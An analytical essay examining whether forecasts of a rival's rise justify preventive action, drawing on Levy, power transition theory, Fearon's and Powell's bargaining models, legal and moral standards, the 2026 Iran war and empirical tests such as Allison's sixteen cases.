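# Do forecasts of power shifts and closing windows justify preventive action?

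## The argument for acting while there is still time

Preventive action is force, sabotage or economic denial that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy notes that historians have found the reasoning behind such action in decisions for war over nearly three thousand years, and he sums it up as "better now than later".

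Israel and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. At a press conference on 12 March, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu (2026), explained why they had not waited. He said Iran had spent decades building missiles and working towards nuclear bombs with the declared goal of destroying Israel. After the twelve-day war of June 2025, he said, Iran had begun restoring both programmes and hiding them deep under mountains, where within a few months no strike could have reached them. He said the new campaign would keep the weapons out of Iran's hands. He had made the argument more bluntly on Fox News on 3 March, as quoted in Rediff's *Iran's nuke programme would've gone 'immune within months'* (2026): "If no action was taken now, no action could be taken in the future."

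Without the names and dates, the argument comes down to four forecasts:

1. The rival will overtake us.
2. It will use its strength against us.
3. Acting now will stop it.
4. Acting later will cost more or fail.

All four forecasts have to be right. If the rival is not going to overtake the state, there is nothing to prevent. If it overtakes but means no harm, the state loses only rank, which Britain accepted when the United States passed it in the late nineteenth century. If acting now will not stop the rival, the state fights a war and still faces a strong enemy, now with a grievance. If acting later would work just as well, the state can wait and find out whether the danger is real. Even a leader who gives each forecast an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, should give all four together only about 41 per cent.

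The word "overtake" in forecast 1 fits Iran only loosely, since nobody expected Iran to outgrow the United States. Levy covers such cases by arguing that a limited gain in strength is most likely to provoke an attack when it carries the weaker side over an important military threshold. The clearest example is the nuclear threshold, but a railway can be another. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian line would let Russia move far more force to East Asia. Where the shift is gradual, Levy expects the temptation to strike to grow with its size, its speed and its apparent permanence. Speed matters because leaders cannot see how far a rival will eventually rise, so they infer it from how fast the rival is rising now.

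Forecast 2 concerns intentions. Levy treats old rivalries, unsettled borders and domestic pressures as possible signs that a rival will exploit its new position. The forecast does not require the rival to be malicious. Theorists who model war as failed bargaining argue that a rising state faces a commitment problem. It cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so even sincere assurances may do little to reassure other states.

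For forecast 3, Levy asks how badly a strike would damage the rival's capabilities, how the rival would respond, and how soon it could rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, he thinks the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. Iran is a difficult case for those who made the argument. According to Rediff, after the strikes of June 2025 Netanyahu announced a historic victory that would last for generations, and President Donald Trump declared the nuclear programme "obliterated". Eight months later Netanyahu said the same programme was months away from immunity. He had either badly overstated the victory or was now overstating the danger. PBS reported that nearly four months after the second campaign began, a deal constrained Netanyahu before he had met his war goals.

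Forecast 4 depends on what else the state could do with the time. It might find allies, rearm or revive its economy, and each of these would make waiting less harmful. Levy's example of a state without such options is Israel in 1955, after Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt. Israeli leaders believed that another war was coming anyway and had failed to get weapons from France or the United States, so an early war looked better to them. Levy also thinks the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a declining state is more likely to find allies later, and a war now is more likely to leave it too weak to face a third power.

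Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, had already split the motive into separate expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how probable a future war is, and how probable victory is. These can vary independently, so a government can correctly predict its decline but misjudge the probability of war. A speech that treats the two predictions as one makes that mistake hard to see.

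Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", but adds that doing nothing about decline is also a gamble, because the rival may turn out as strong and hostile as the pessimists feared. Politicians' instincts are not a reliable guide to which risk to take. A leader who goes to war today faces the political consequences, but can leave the consequences of delay to a successor, which favours waiting. However, psychologists have found that people take larger risks when they expect a loss, so leaders who expect their country to decline may be more willing to fight.

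### Prevention, pre-emption and windows

Preventive and pre-emptive attacks are different, though politicians often use the terms interchangeably. A state attacks pre-emptively when its leaders would rather have no war but believe the other side is about to strike and want the advantage of moving first. On Levy's account, leaders who act preventively do want a war in the short term, because they expect a worse one later. Troops massing at a border can support a claim of imminent attack, but any claim about a rival's strength and intentions five years from now involves a good deal of guesswork. Legal and moral judgements of striking first also depend largely on whether the attack is pre-emptive or preventive.

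Which side fires first does not show which motive was at work. In Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. Levy is also wary of the label "preventive war", because most wars have several causes and he knows of none in which the preventive motive was sufficient alone. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy that contributed to a war.

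A window of opportunity is a limited period in which a state can act against a rival more easily than it could later. A window of vulnerability is a period in which people think a state is exposed to attack because a rival is temporarily ahead. The same period can be a window of opportunity for one state and a window of vulnerability for its rival. One window can also follow the other, as when a declining state believes that it can still attack easily now but will be vulnerable later.

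American strategists gave the second phrase its best-known use during the Cold War, when they feared that a Soviet first strike could, at least in theory, destroy nearly all the American missiles in silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the underlying assessment easily defensible from a Western standpoint but found no Soviet authority who endorsed the window thesis. A count of missiles and silos helps show whether an attack is feasible, but it cannot settle forecast 2, that the other side sees an opening and wants to use it.

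Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, describes three ways a closing window can lead to war. The declining state may attack because it prefers war now to war later. It may rush to settle disputes before its power wanes, and blunder in its diplomacy. Or it may give up on diplomacy because it expects the rising state to break today's agreements once it is stronger, leaving disputes to worsen until war breaks out. Only the first involves a decision for preventive war, so a widespread belief that time is running out can contribute to war even where nobody has proposed to strike.

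According to Van Evera, windows or false perceptions of them arguably caused nine major wars since 1756. He holds that real windows are few and seldom large, but that governments often exaggerate them and then act on the exaggeration. He tests the theory with case studies of Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States in the early 1950s. Three cases can show how the belief that time is running out affects leaders, but they cannot establish how rare real windows are. Still, if he is even roughly right, a government's sincere alarm is weak evidence for forecast 4.

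### Power transition theory

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in *World Politics* in 1958, is the best-developed account of why a rival's rise might be dangerous. He pictured the world's states as a hierarchy, with a dominant state at the top, the other great powers beneath it, and the middling and small powers below them. The dominant state has shaped the international order, the rules and norms by which states deal with one another, and that order benefits it and the states content to live under it.

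Because states grow at different rates, a weaker great power may catch up with the dominant state. Organski's followers speak of parity once the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the dominant state's power, which they usually measure by economic output, and of overtaking when it pulls ahead. The theory also depends on satisfaction, the degree to which the challenger accepts the existing order. A satisfied challenger wants a bigger share but has no reason to fight over the rules. This explains, on the theory's account, the peaceful change at the end of the nineteenth century. The American economy passed the British one between 1875 and 1880, and both countries were broadly content with the order that Britain had built. A power transition becomes dangerous when the challenger is both nearly equal and dissatisfied, so the theory requires both forecasts 1 and 2.

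Satisfaction is also the part of the theory that scholars have found hardest to measure. In *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), a set of reviews by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues of Steve Chan's critical book *Thucydides's Trap?*, Levy reports that scholars have tried the similarity of states' alliances and the interest rates at which states borrow, without reaching agreement. Anyone who invokes the theory against a particular rival therefore has to judge that rival's aims by some other means.

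Robert Gilpin offered a related theory in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He saw the great danger as hegemonic war, which decides which state will lead the whole international system and set its rules. Such a war becomes likely when uneven growth has changed the balance of power but the order still reflects the old one. Levy admires the book's history and theory but notes that it did not lead to a sustained programme of testing.

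Graham Allison, of Harvard University, gave the idea its popular name, "Thucydides's Trap". In *Destined for War* (2017), he took the Greek historian Thucydides's claim that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war between them inevitable, and applied it to China and the United States. Allison argues that a rising power and a ruling one come under heavy pressure to fight, but that skilful statecraft can relieve it. He has influenced policymakers and the public more than scholars. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, several scholars complain that he repackaged Organski's work with little acknowledgement. Chan worries that if analysts keep telling leaders that transitions are dangerous, leaders may treat the rival as an enemy and bring on the conflict they feared.

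Power transition theory forecasts when war is likely but contains no recommendation to attack. Tadeusz Kugler, a reviewer in the roundtable who defends the theory, stresses that its early versions did not claim that transitions cause war, only that war is most likely during them, and that its policy advice aims at peaceful transition. Ronald Tammen and other members of Organski's school went further in 2000, arguing that a preventive war would be counterproductive for the dominant state because it would break the rules of that state's own order and might split its alliance. Levy is not convinced, and suggests that allies who like the present order are unlikely to fear a broken rule more than a new dominant power. But he is disputing only one reason for restraint, and his objection does not turn the theory into a reason to attack.

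Advocates of preventive action also depart from the theory on which state starts the war. They expect the declining state to start it, because that state believes the challenger will wait and then make demands that it will be too weak to refuse, whereas in Organski's version the rising state attacks. Organski thought it would do so before it drew level, though he also called an attack by the weaker side foolish. Levy likewise argues that a challenger that attacks early will probably lose, while one that waits can bargain from strength. After studying the cases more thoroughly, Organski and Jacek Kugler concluded in *The War Ledger* (1980) that the challenger attacked only after overtaking. Tammen and his colleagues later reported that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls afterwards, so the question of timing remains open.

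Levy treats these as two separate mechanisms by which a transition might end in war, and he thinks that both supporters and critics of the theory have paid far too little attention to who attacks whom. Little matters more when judging an argument for striking first. If rising states start these wars, a declining state that strikes early may be preventing an attack. But if declining states start them, the wars are themselves preventive, and they are evidence of the danger of acting on fear of a rising state. A count of transitions that ended in war is consistent with either explanation.

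### From export restrictions to invasion

Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force and treats covert action, rearmament, alliances and containment as other means to the same end. The wider term, "preventive action", is useful because it groups the milder measures with the more drastic ones, and the same four forecasts support them all. The measures differ in how certain a government must be that the forecasts are true.

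Export restrictions are a relatively low-risk measure. A government that refuses to sell a rival some advanced machine loses sales and goodwill, but it can lift the ban if it has misjudged the rival. A reasonable case for forecasts 1 and 2 might be enough to justify such a ban. Sabotage is riskier, because the rival may discover who did it and retaliate, and the expected benefit is often smaller. Netanyahu claimed credit for years of overt and covert operations that had "delayed" Iran. If a measure can only delay a rival, forecast 3 becomes a prediction that it will slow the rival rather than stop it, and the government needs some idea of what it will do with the time.

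Bombing a single facility, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, requires stronger evidence still. The attacker needs to know where the important equipment is and how long the target would take to replace it. It also has to judge whether the target will retaliate, because a limited strike can grow into a full war that nobody would have chosen on the original evidence. Invasion requires the most evidence. American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a main justification for war in 1991 and above all in 2003. An invading government cannot recover the lives and money lost if one of its forecasts proves false, so it needs strong evidence for all of them.

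Milder preventive measures, such as embargoes, carry their own danger. In an essay that appeared alongside Levy's, Dale Copeland explains Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a preventive war by a state that saw its prospects worsening. Trade restrictions that had grown out of the Depression threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and its leaders decided that a desperate war was the lesser evil while they could still fight one. Economic denial can thus give its target a window of opportunity, so a government that chooses an embargo as a milder alternative to bombing has to consider whether its rival will conclude that it, too, must act before it is too late.

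## Working out how likely the threat must be

An attack costs lives and money whether or not the danger behind it was real, so a government that fears a rival has to decide how probable the danger must be before it acts. Call the loss it will suffer if the threat comes true L, the cost of acting now C, and the share of the risk that acting would remove e. If the threat has probability p, a state that does nothing can expect to lose pL. A state that acts pays C for certain and still faces whatever risk remains, so it can expect to lose C + (1 − e)pL. Acting is cheaper only when

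p > C/(eL)

The amount on the right is the threshold probability: how likely the threat must be before acting costs less than not acting.

Suppose L is 100, C is 30 and a strike would halve the risk, so e is 0.5. The threshold is then 30/50, or 60 per cent. Suppose also that analysts see a 70 per cent chance that the rival will overtake and a 50 per cent chance that, having overtaken, it will attack. The threat requires both, so its probability is 35 per cent. The strike therefore falls well short of the threshold, even though either of the analysts' numbers could sound alarming on its own.

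The same 35 per cent probability can justify a milder measure. An export ban that cost 5 and removed a fifth of the risk would have a threshold of 25 per cent.

Forecasts 1 and 2, that the rival will overtake and then use its strength, together make up p. Forecast 3, that acting will work, is e, and it affects the answer as much as the size of the threat does. If the strike in the example would remove 70 per cent of the risk, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. If it would remove only 30 per cent, the threshold is 100 per cent, and the strike would not be worthwhile even if an attack were certain. A government may know a great deal about its rival's plans and still have little idea how much of the risk a strike would remove.

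Richard Posner, an American judge, defended this kind of reasoning on the blog he shared with the economist Gary Becker. Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* quotes him imagining an adversary with a 50 per cent chance of attacking later and inflicting a loss of 100. He argued that a rational decision for war should compare the costs and benefits "to the nation", and that preventive war therefore could not be ruled out in every case. The Crooked Timber blogger suspected a hoax. The method is sound as far as it goes, but counting only costs and benefits "to the nation" leaves out the people on the other side. If including them raised C from 30 to 50, the threat would have to be certain to justify preventive war.

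### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. A government can usually wait as well. The value of waiting is what it gains by delaying a damaging, irreversible step until it knows more.

Suppose the probability of the threat rises to 70 per cent, which is above the threshold. Striking now removes half of an expected loss of 70 but causes a loss of 30, so it is worth 5 more than doing nothing. The state could instead wait a year, learn for certain whether the threat is real, and strike only if it is. By then the rival has strengthened its defences, and a strike removes only 40 per cent of the risk. If the threat is real, striking prevents a loss of 40 and causes a loss of 30, for a net gain of 10. If the threat is not real, the state does not strike and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 more than doing nothing, which is better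 than striking now.

If the rival digs faster and e falls to 0.35, waiting is worth only 3.5 and the state should strike at once. The two options break even at an e of about 0.37. Forecast 4, that acting later will be harder or fail, therefore has to include a rate. A leader who says only that the window is closing has not given a reason to strike, because the loss from delay may be smaller than the value of learning more.

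Waiting looks good here on the assumptions that the year brings perfect knowledge and that the rival does not attack during it. Relaxing either assumption, with e still at 0.4 after the delay, can make striking now the better choice. If the new evidence is right only 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3.8 and striking now is better. The evidence has to be right at least about 88 per cent of the time to make the delay worthwhile. If a rival that means to attack has more than about a 29 per cent chance of doing so within the year, even perfect knowledge would come too late often enough to favour striking now.

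Waiting also matters to a state that puts the likelihood of the threat below the threshold. If its estimate is 35 per cent, striking now is worth −12.5, but waiting to learn the truth is worth +3.5, because the state can still act if its fears prove correct.

British policy before the Second World War is an example of this kind of learning. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) quotes Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, shortly after Germany annexed Austria. Cadogan was willing to believe that this was the first step in an eastward expansion, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. By the last days of August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. By the time the British had learned what they needed to know about Hitler's aims, he had already taken Czechoslovakia.

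### Why a declining state might fight

The examples so far assumed a number for the feared loss. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, the loss comes from bargaining between the two states. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is destructive and risky, there is, under very broad conditions, some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states may still fail to reach one because they hide what they know about their strength and resolve, or because of the commitment problem, which is how he explains preventive war.

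A rising state, A, and a declining state, B, dispute a prize worth 1 a year to whoever controls all of it. Each year A demands a share, and B accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win a war with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability, p₂, in any later year. War does B one-off damage worth c. Both states value next year's benefits at δ times this year's, where δ is somewhat below 1, so controlling the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

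If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If B keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year, because A has nothing more to offer than the whole prize. From next year A is stronger, and it will raise its demand until B is only just willing to accept. B is then left with what it could have got by fighting at that point, which is (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. Discounting that by a year makes peace worth at most

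1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

B fights if war is worth more than peace. Multiply both expressions by (1 − δ), cancel what they share, and the condition is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Fearon gives the same inequality. It means that B attacks when its expected decline is too large relative to its costs of fighting.

If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.4 and c = 3, the whole prize is worth 10 and the right-hand side of the condition is 0.03. If A's chance of winning will rise to 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.14 and B fights, because war is worth 3 to it and peace only 1.9. If the chance will rise only to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.005, peace is worth 3.25, and B stays at peace. The threshold is just under 0.48. A shift of about eight percentage points is therefore enough to make B fight, even though its losses from fighting equal 30% of the whole prize.

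Real governments, unlike B in Fearon's model, do not know exactly how strong a rival will become, and Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have built a theory of preventive war around that uncertainty. Suppose A's chance of winning may either rise to 0.6 or stay at 0.4. If it stays at 0.4, peace is worth 3.7 to B. War is worth 3 either way, so an unnecessary war leaves B 0.7 worse off, while the shift, if it comes, reduces the value of peace to B by 1.8. B should fight only if the probability of the shift is greater than 0.7/1.8, or about 39 per cent. This follows from the threshold formula, with e equal to 1 because war in the model settles the matter for good.

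B loses so little from an unnecessary war because peace in this model is a poor deal for B, as A uses B's reluctance to fight to extract every concession it can. If A instead demanded only a share equal to its chance of winning, peace would be worth 4.6 to B even after the shift to 0.6, and B would have no reason to attack. The answer therefore depends in large part on how hard the rising state will bargain, which brings the argument back to forecast 2.

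Forecast 2 is different, though. Fearon stresses that his declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil. Worse terms in later negotiations are usually a much smaller L than an invasion, so it matters which of the two an advocate of preventive action is predicting.

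Robert Powell extended the analysis by asking how large a shift has to be to cause war. His general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the states together save by not fighting. He shows that this condition also covers pre-emptive attacks, since a state that bargains instead of striking first gives the advantage to the other side, and some disputes over strategic territory, where one concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

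In Powell's version of the preventive case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize for good, and the declining state makes the offers. If Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning, very patient states fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it would destroy 30 per cent, the rise has to exceed 43 points, so a move from 0.4 to 0.6 would leave the peace intact. That threshold is far above the other model's eight points for a roughly as destructive war. The two models differ in who makes the offers and how they count the damage, so neither figure shows when real states fight. In both models, a slow or modest decline is a poor reason for war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) add in *An Economic Theory of War* that the large, rapid economic shifts such theories need are "exceedingly rare". A rival about to cross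 a nuclear threshold fits the models better than one whose economy is growing a few points faster.

Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that a war to remove the threat would be cheaper. President Dwight Eisenhower seems to have considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ready for a Soviet attack might oblige Americans to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". In the simplest case, where attackers gain no special advantage, Powell finds that at least one patient state prefers war once the two sides' combined military spending exceeds the share of resources that fighting would destroy. The threshold formula should therefore include yearly spending on deterrence in the cost of doing nothing.

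Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the commitment explanation for war does not specify how fighting solves the problem that caused it. In Fearon's model, the winner keeps everything from then on. A government that bombs a few laboratories does not gain that lasting control, and its rival is no more able to make believable promises than before.

A war may fit these models perfectly and still be unjustified. When Fearon calls a preventive attack rational, he means that the declining state expects more from war than from peace. A has broken no agreement and threatened nobody; it has only become stronger. Some settlement would also leave both states better off than war, if somebody could enforce it. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, because this can avert an attack. He reads the old European practice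 of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, as an example. A government that appeals to the commitment problem should therefore be able to explain why inspections, limits on forces or an outside guarantor would not solve it.

### What law and morality require

The traditional legal test is whether an attack is imminent. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required that the force be proportionate. Lawyers still use the *Caroline* standard to define the limit of lawful pre-emptive attack. Preventive action fails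 it almost by definition, because a government that can choose between acting this year and acting next year has time to deliberate.

The text of the United Nations Charter of 1945 is stricter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force against wider threats to peace. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before an imminent attack begins. In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change accepted that it may, but said that a state with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. A state that cannot persuade the Council, or that faces a veto, cannot legally take preventive action.

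Netanyahu's case for the war of 2026 shows how easily the two kinds of urgency can be confused. He warned that Iran's programmes would soon be out of reach, which set a deadline for attacking Iran. The *Caroline* standard instead concerns how soon Iran would attack. A closing window can be a good reason for haste in the threshold calculation without having any bearing on imminence.

Some legal scholars would loosen the rule. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model decisions to use force against "rogue" states and conclude that under certain conditions it may be proper to widen self-defence beyond imminent threats. (This Posner is Eric, the judge's son.)

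The philosopher Michael Walzer had already partly relaxed the imminence requirement in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He allows a state to strike first when its enemy has shown an intent to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and has created a situation in which waiting greatly increases the danger. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met these conditions. But he ruled out war merely to stop a rival from growing stronger, because greater strength alone is neither a threat nor a wrong. Walzer therefore wants forecast 2 to rest on what the rival is doing, and he doesn't accept confidence in forecast 1, however strong, as a substitute for forecast 2.

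David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), defends a similar restriction for a different reason. He rejects Walzer's argument from the rights of states and asks what would happen if everyone followed the more permissive rule. He argues that a general permission for preventive war would make wars too frequent and too routine. Every pair of rivals could invoke it, and in many pairs both sides would have grounds to do so.

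Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of 100 tense rivalries will end in an attack if nobody acts, and that each threatened government judges its own case correctly 80 per cent of the time. If preventive strikes were generally permitted, governments would strike in eight of the ten dangerous cases and in 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 31 per cent of these 26 preventive wars would be aimed at a real threat, even though each government's judgement is right four times out of five. With the values used earlier, the wars would cause losses of 780 and prevent losses of 400. Most of the strikes would be mistaken because the base rate, meaning how often an outcome has followed in comparable cases, is low. If half the rivalries were heading for war, the same judgement would produce 40 justified strikes and ten mistaken ones.

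The numbers also don't include the effect that claiming a right to attack early would have on a rival. A state that knows its rival claims this right has more reason to fear an attack, and so to strike first itself. Permitting early attacks would therefore raise the probabilities that governments were trying to estimate.

Dipert (2006), a philosopher's reply to this line of argument, uses game-theory simulations to show that letting all nations wage preventive war need not lead to more wars than forbidding it. This is possible because some states might not build up their militaries if they knew that doing so would bring an attack. A simulation is enough to refute the claim that a general permission must always produce more wars. Whether it would do so among real governments depends on how often they misread one another, and they would have to read one another quite accurately before the arithmetic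 above favoured preventive war.

Luban would permit prevention, under certain conditions, against serious threats from rogue states. He excludes threats to a country's interest in a rising standard of living, and threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions. The second exclusion matters for power transitions, since a country whose economy overtakes another's has usually not set out to endanger anyone. Byrne, reviewing *Preemption*, a collection edited by Henry Shue and David Rodin, counts four essays that accept preventive war within limits, including Luban's. Allen Buchanan would require effective institutions to regulate the decision, and Shue sets conditions that Byrne thinks nobody could meet.

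### When survival is at stake

The strongest objection to this restraint is that some threats are too large for ordinary caution. If a rival might destroy the country, or gain permanent control over it through some new weapon or a lead in AI, missing one real threat could do more harm than many mistaken wars. The threshold formula appears to support this. Raising L from 100 to 10,000, with C still at 30 and e at 0.5, lowers the threshold from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent, which almost any hostile rival with a promising laboratory would meet.

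The trouble is that C has stayed at 30. A strike against a rival capable of destroying the country may provoke it into doing so. Let f be the chance that a strike brings on a disaster of size L from a rival that would otherwise have left the state alone. Acting then pays only when

p > (C + fL)/((e + f)L)

With C at 30 and e at 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the strike provokes a disaster (f) | Threshold if L = 100 | Threshold if L = 10,000 |
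|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 34% |

The reply is partly right, because larger stakes still lower the threshold. But if a strike has a one-in-ten chance of provoking the disaster, no increase in L can bring the threshold below about 17 per cent. The loss appears on both sides of the comparison, and beyond a certain size it cancels out. The threshold is then f/(e + f), which depends on how likely the strike is to work and how likely it is to backfire.

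There is also reason to expect f to be higher when survival is at stake. A government that believes its rival is about to gain the power to destroy it may attack more than a laboratory, and the rival's leaders may conclude that they are fighting for survival too. They can make the same calculation with the same enormous L and find that they should have struck first.

High stakes do not always make it better to strike now, either. If L is 10,000, f is 0.1 and the probability of the threat is 20 per cent, just above the threshold, striking now is worth +170. Waiting a year for certain knowledge, with e falling from 0.5 to 0.4 as before, is worth +794, because the state avoids a four-in-five chance of attacking a harmless rival and perhaps provoking a catastrophe. Waiting would still be better if the evidence were right only two times in three. At a probability of 70 per cent, however, striking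 now is worth +3,170 and waiting +2,779. So a government that invokes national survival still has to show that the threat is probable and that its strike would not provoke the disaster it fears.

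## Checking the claim that a change of rank leads to war

People who think a rising rival is probably dangerous usually argue that rising states have often fought the states they were overtaking, so this one is likely to do the same. To use that record in the threshold calculation, a government needs the base rate of war among overtakings. Scholars' estimates range from about one in seven to three in four, depending on which cases they accept.

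### Tests that support the theory

Organski and Kugler ran the first systematic test in *The War Ledger*. They measured power by national output from 1860 to 1975 and divided those years into periods of roughly two decades. They focused on "contenders", meaning the strongest state and any other with at least 80 per cent of its power, or the three strongest if no other state reached that level. They sorted pairs of contenders by whether the two were roughly equal and whether one was overtaking the other, then checked which pairs fought a major war.

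That gave them 20 cases. In ten, neither state overtook the other, and none led to war. In the other ten, one state overtook the other, and five led to war. If the cases were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, which supports the claim that overtaking is dangerous. But a government that knew only that a rival was overtaking it should have put the chance of war at just one in two. The chance that the rival would attack was lower if declining states started any of the five wars.

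But the five cases were not independent, because they came from at most four wars: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. Chan objects to counting the first two, and in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues Levy agrees with him, because none of the states that fought them was trying to challenge Britain or the global order. Without them, the only evidence that overtakings lead to war is the two world wars. Levy thinks the theory is also wrong to treat those as a contest between Britain and Germany for first place in the world. In his view, Germany mainly wanted to dominate the European continent and, in 1914, feared the growth of Russia.

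*Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama, 1988) looked at all the great powers since 1816, not just the contenders, and still found a link between overtaking and war. *Power, Alliance, and Major Wars* (Woosang Kim, 1989) added the help that each state could expect from allies, which Organski had left out, and found that great powers were more likely to fight when the two sides, allies included, were about equal. If Kim is right, a declining state can change the odds of war by finding an ally, without trying to stop its rival's growth.

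None of this explains why drawing level should matter so much. In the bargaining models described earlier, a foreseeable rise from 50 to 70 per cent of the declining state's strength could worsen that state's future terms as much as a rise from 90 to 110 per cent. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) tested this idea more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. They estimated the expected shift in the balance between two states and found that preventive war became more likely as that shift grew. This is the best supporting evidence because it concerns what leaders might have foreseen rather than what happened afterwards. However, most pairs of states are at peace in most years, so a large expected shift can multiply the risk of war several times and still leave war unlikely.

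Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition theory in the roundtable, cites a 2003 article by Douglas Lemke as showing that dominant powers strike first less often than challengers that have already overtaken them. If so, a dominant power has some reason to fear being overtaken. Lemke's result is compatible with Bell and Johnson's finding, since most states that expect to decline are not the world's dominant power. An essay in The American Interest (2018) places the danger later still, when rising powers peak before they have fulfilled their ambitions.

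### Counts in which most transitions are peaceful

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that power transitions were remarkably rare, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of wars than the cause. Uneven economic growth, which drives the process in Organski's theory, seldom produced them. They also found no state that had been strong enough, for any extended period, to arrange the international system to suit itself at the other great powers' expense.

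In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow describes a ranking of states by GDP multiplied by population. On that measure, the lead has changed hands only three times since 1648. Russia passed Spain in the early 1700s, the United States passed Russia in 1895, and China passed the United States in the 1980s. None of these changes led to a war between the two states involved. But few people in the 1980s would have called China the world's leading power, and Lebow accepts that his ranking has little to do with what people believed at the time. People generally saw France as the leading power until 1815, and Britain for much of the century after that.

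For his study of why wars begin, Lebow relied instead on historians' judgements of each state's rank. He and Valentino had collected 93 wars since 1648 that each involved at least one dominant, great or rising power and killed at least 1,000 people in combat. He argues that rising and dominant powers rarely fight each other. A rising state wants the great powers to accept it as one of them, and attacking a leading member would make that less likely. It therefore prefers to attack weak neighbours or declining empires, as the United States did in fighting Spain, and Japan in fighting China. The established powers usually respond by recognising the newcomer. Lebow thinks the largest wars begin as limited attacks on weaker states and escalate by accident.

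This result depends partly on how he labels states. He classes Germany as an established great power from 1871, so it cannot count as a rising power in either world war. He also classes no state as dominant between 1815 and 1917, which rules out any war between a rising and a dominant power in that period. A follower of Organski would call Germany a challenger and treat both world wars as evidence against this result.

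The claim that wars cause transitions matters more to a government considering a strike. People came to see the United States as the leading power only at the end of the First World War, after the fighting had exhausted its competitors. If war often produces the change in rank, a study that only notes that the two happened close together will exaggerate how dangerous the change was. Lebow and Valentino also find that war rarely resolves the conflicts of interest that a transition creates, so even where a war is winnable, there is reason to doubt forecast 3, that acting now will stop the rival.

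In *Twilight of the Titans*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent found that European great powers in decline between the 1870s and the 1920s frequently cut back their commitments to rebuild their strength. A review of the book in *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020) objects that hardly any of these states feared for its survival when it cut back. The exception was Britain, which faced a growing German navy in 1908, but the reviewer thinks Britain should not count as a state that cut back, because it increased its naval budget every year until the war. The book is good evidence that decline alone seldom leads a state to attack, but weaker evidence about a state that thinks its rival may destroy it.

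### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known figure comes from the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's project at Harvard. It lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. These cases suggest that such a rivalry is more likely than not to end in war, but only if they are independent and Allison chose them by a rule that ignored how they ended. Under those conditions, 12 or more wars would be unlikely if the chance of war were even, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 16 tosses only about 4 per cent of the time.

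Graduate students and faculty at New York University who set out to replicate Allison's project found no formal definition of "rising power" or "ruling power". Allison's team took the terms from the history books it used, and where those books differed it followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team was still assembling its measures of national power. Other researchers therefore cannot apply the rule themselves to check whether it produces the same list. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, asks why the list includes Germany's rise past Britain and France since the 1990s but omits the American takeover of France's role in Indochina.

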